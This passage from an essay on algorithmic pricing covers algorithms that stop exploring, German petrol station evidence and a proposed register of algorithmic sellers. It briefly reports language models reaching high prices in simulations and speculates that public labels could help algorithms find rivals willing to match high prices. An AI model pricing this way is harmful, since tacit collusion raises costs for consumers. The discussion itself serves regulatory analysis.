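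Some algorithms may keep prices high simply because they stop experimenting before they find that a lower price would earn more. Hadfield and Koh cite work in which forcing algorithms to explore more brought prices closer to the competitive level. Similarly, a few unlucky results can teach trading algorithms to all trade too cautiously. Language models have also reached high prices in simulations, so the problem isn't limited to older algorithms.

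The real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which seem to have adopted pricing software from 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) that profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The economists had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. A register would have given them that list, and could help a regulator find markets where every seller uses an algorithm.

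If the German pattern held in a market reserved for algorithms, separation could raise prices by removing the sellers without algorithms, who keep prices down. This is conjecture, because people didn't necessarily set the prices at the stations without the software. Public labels might also raise prices by helping algorithms identify rivals that are likely to match a high price. A register that only regulators can read avoids this risk.
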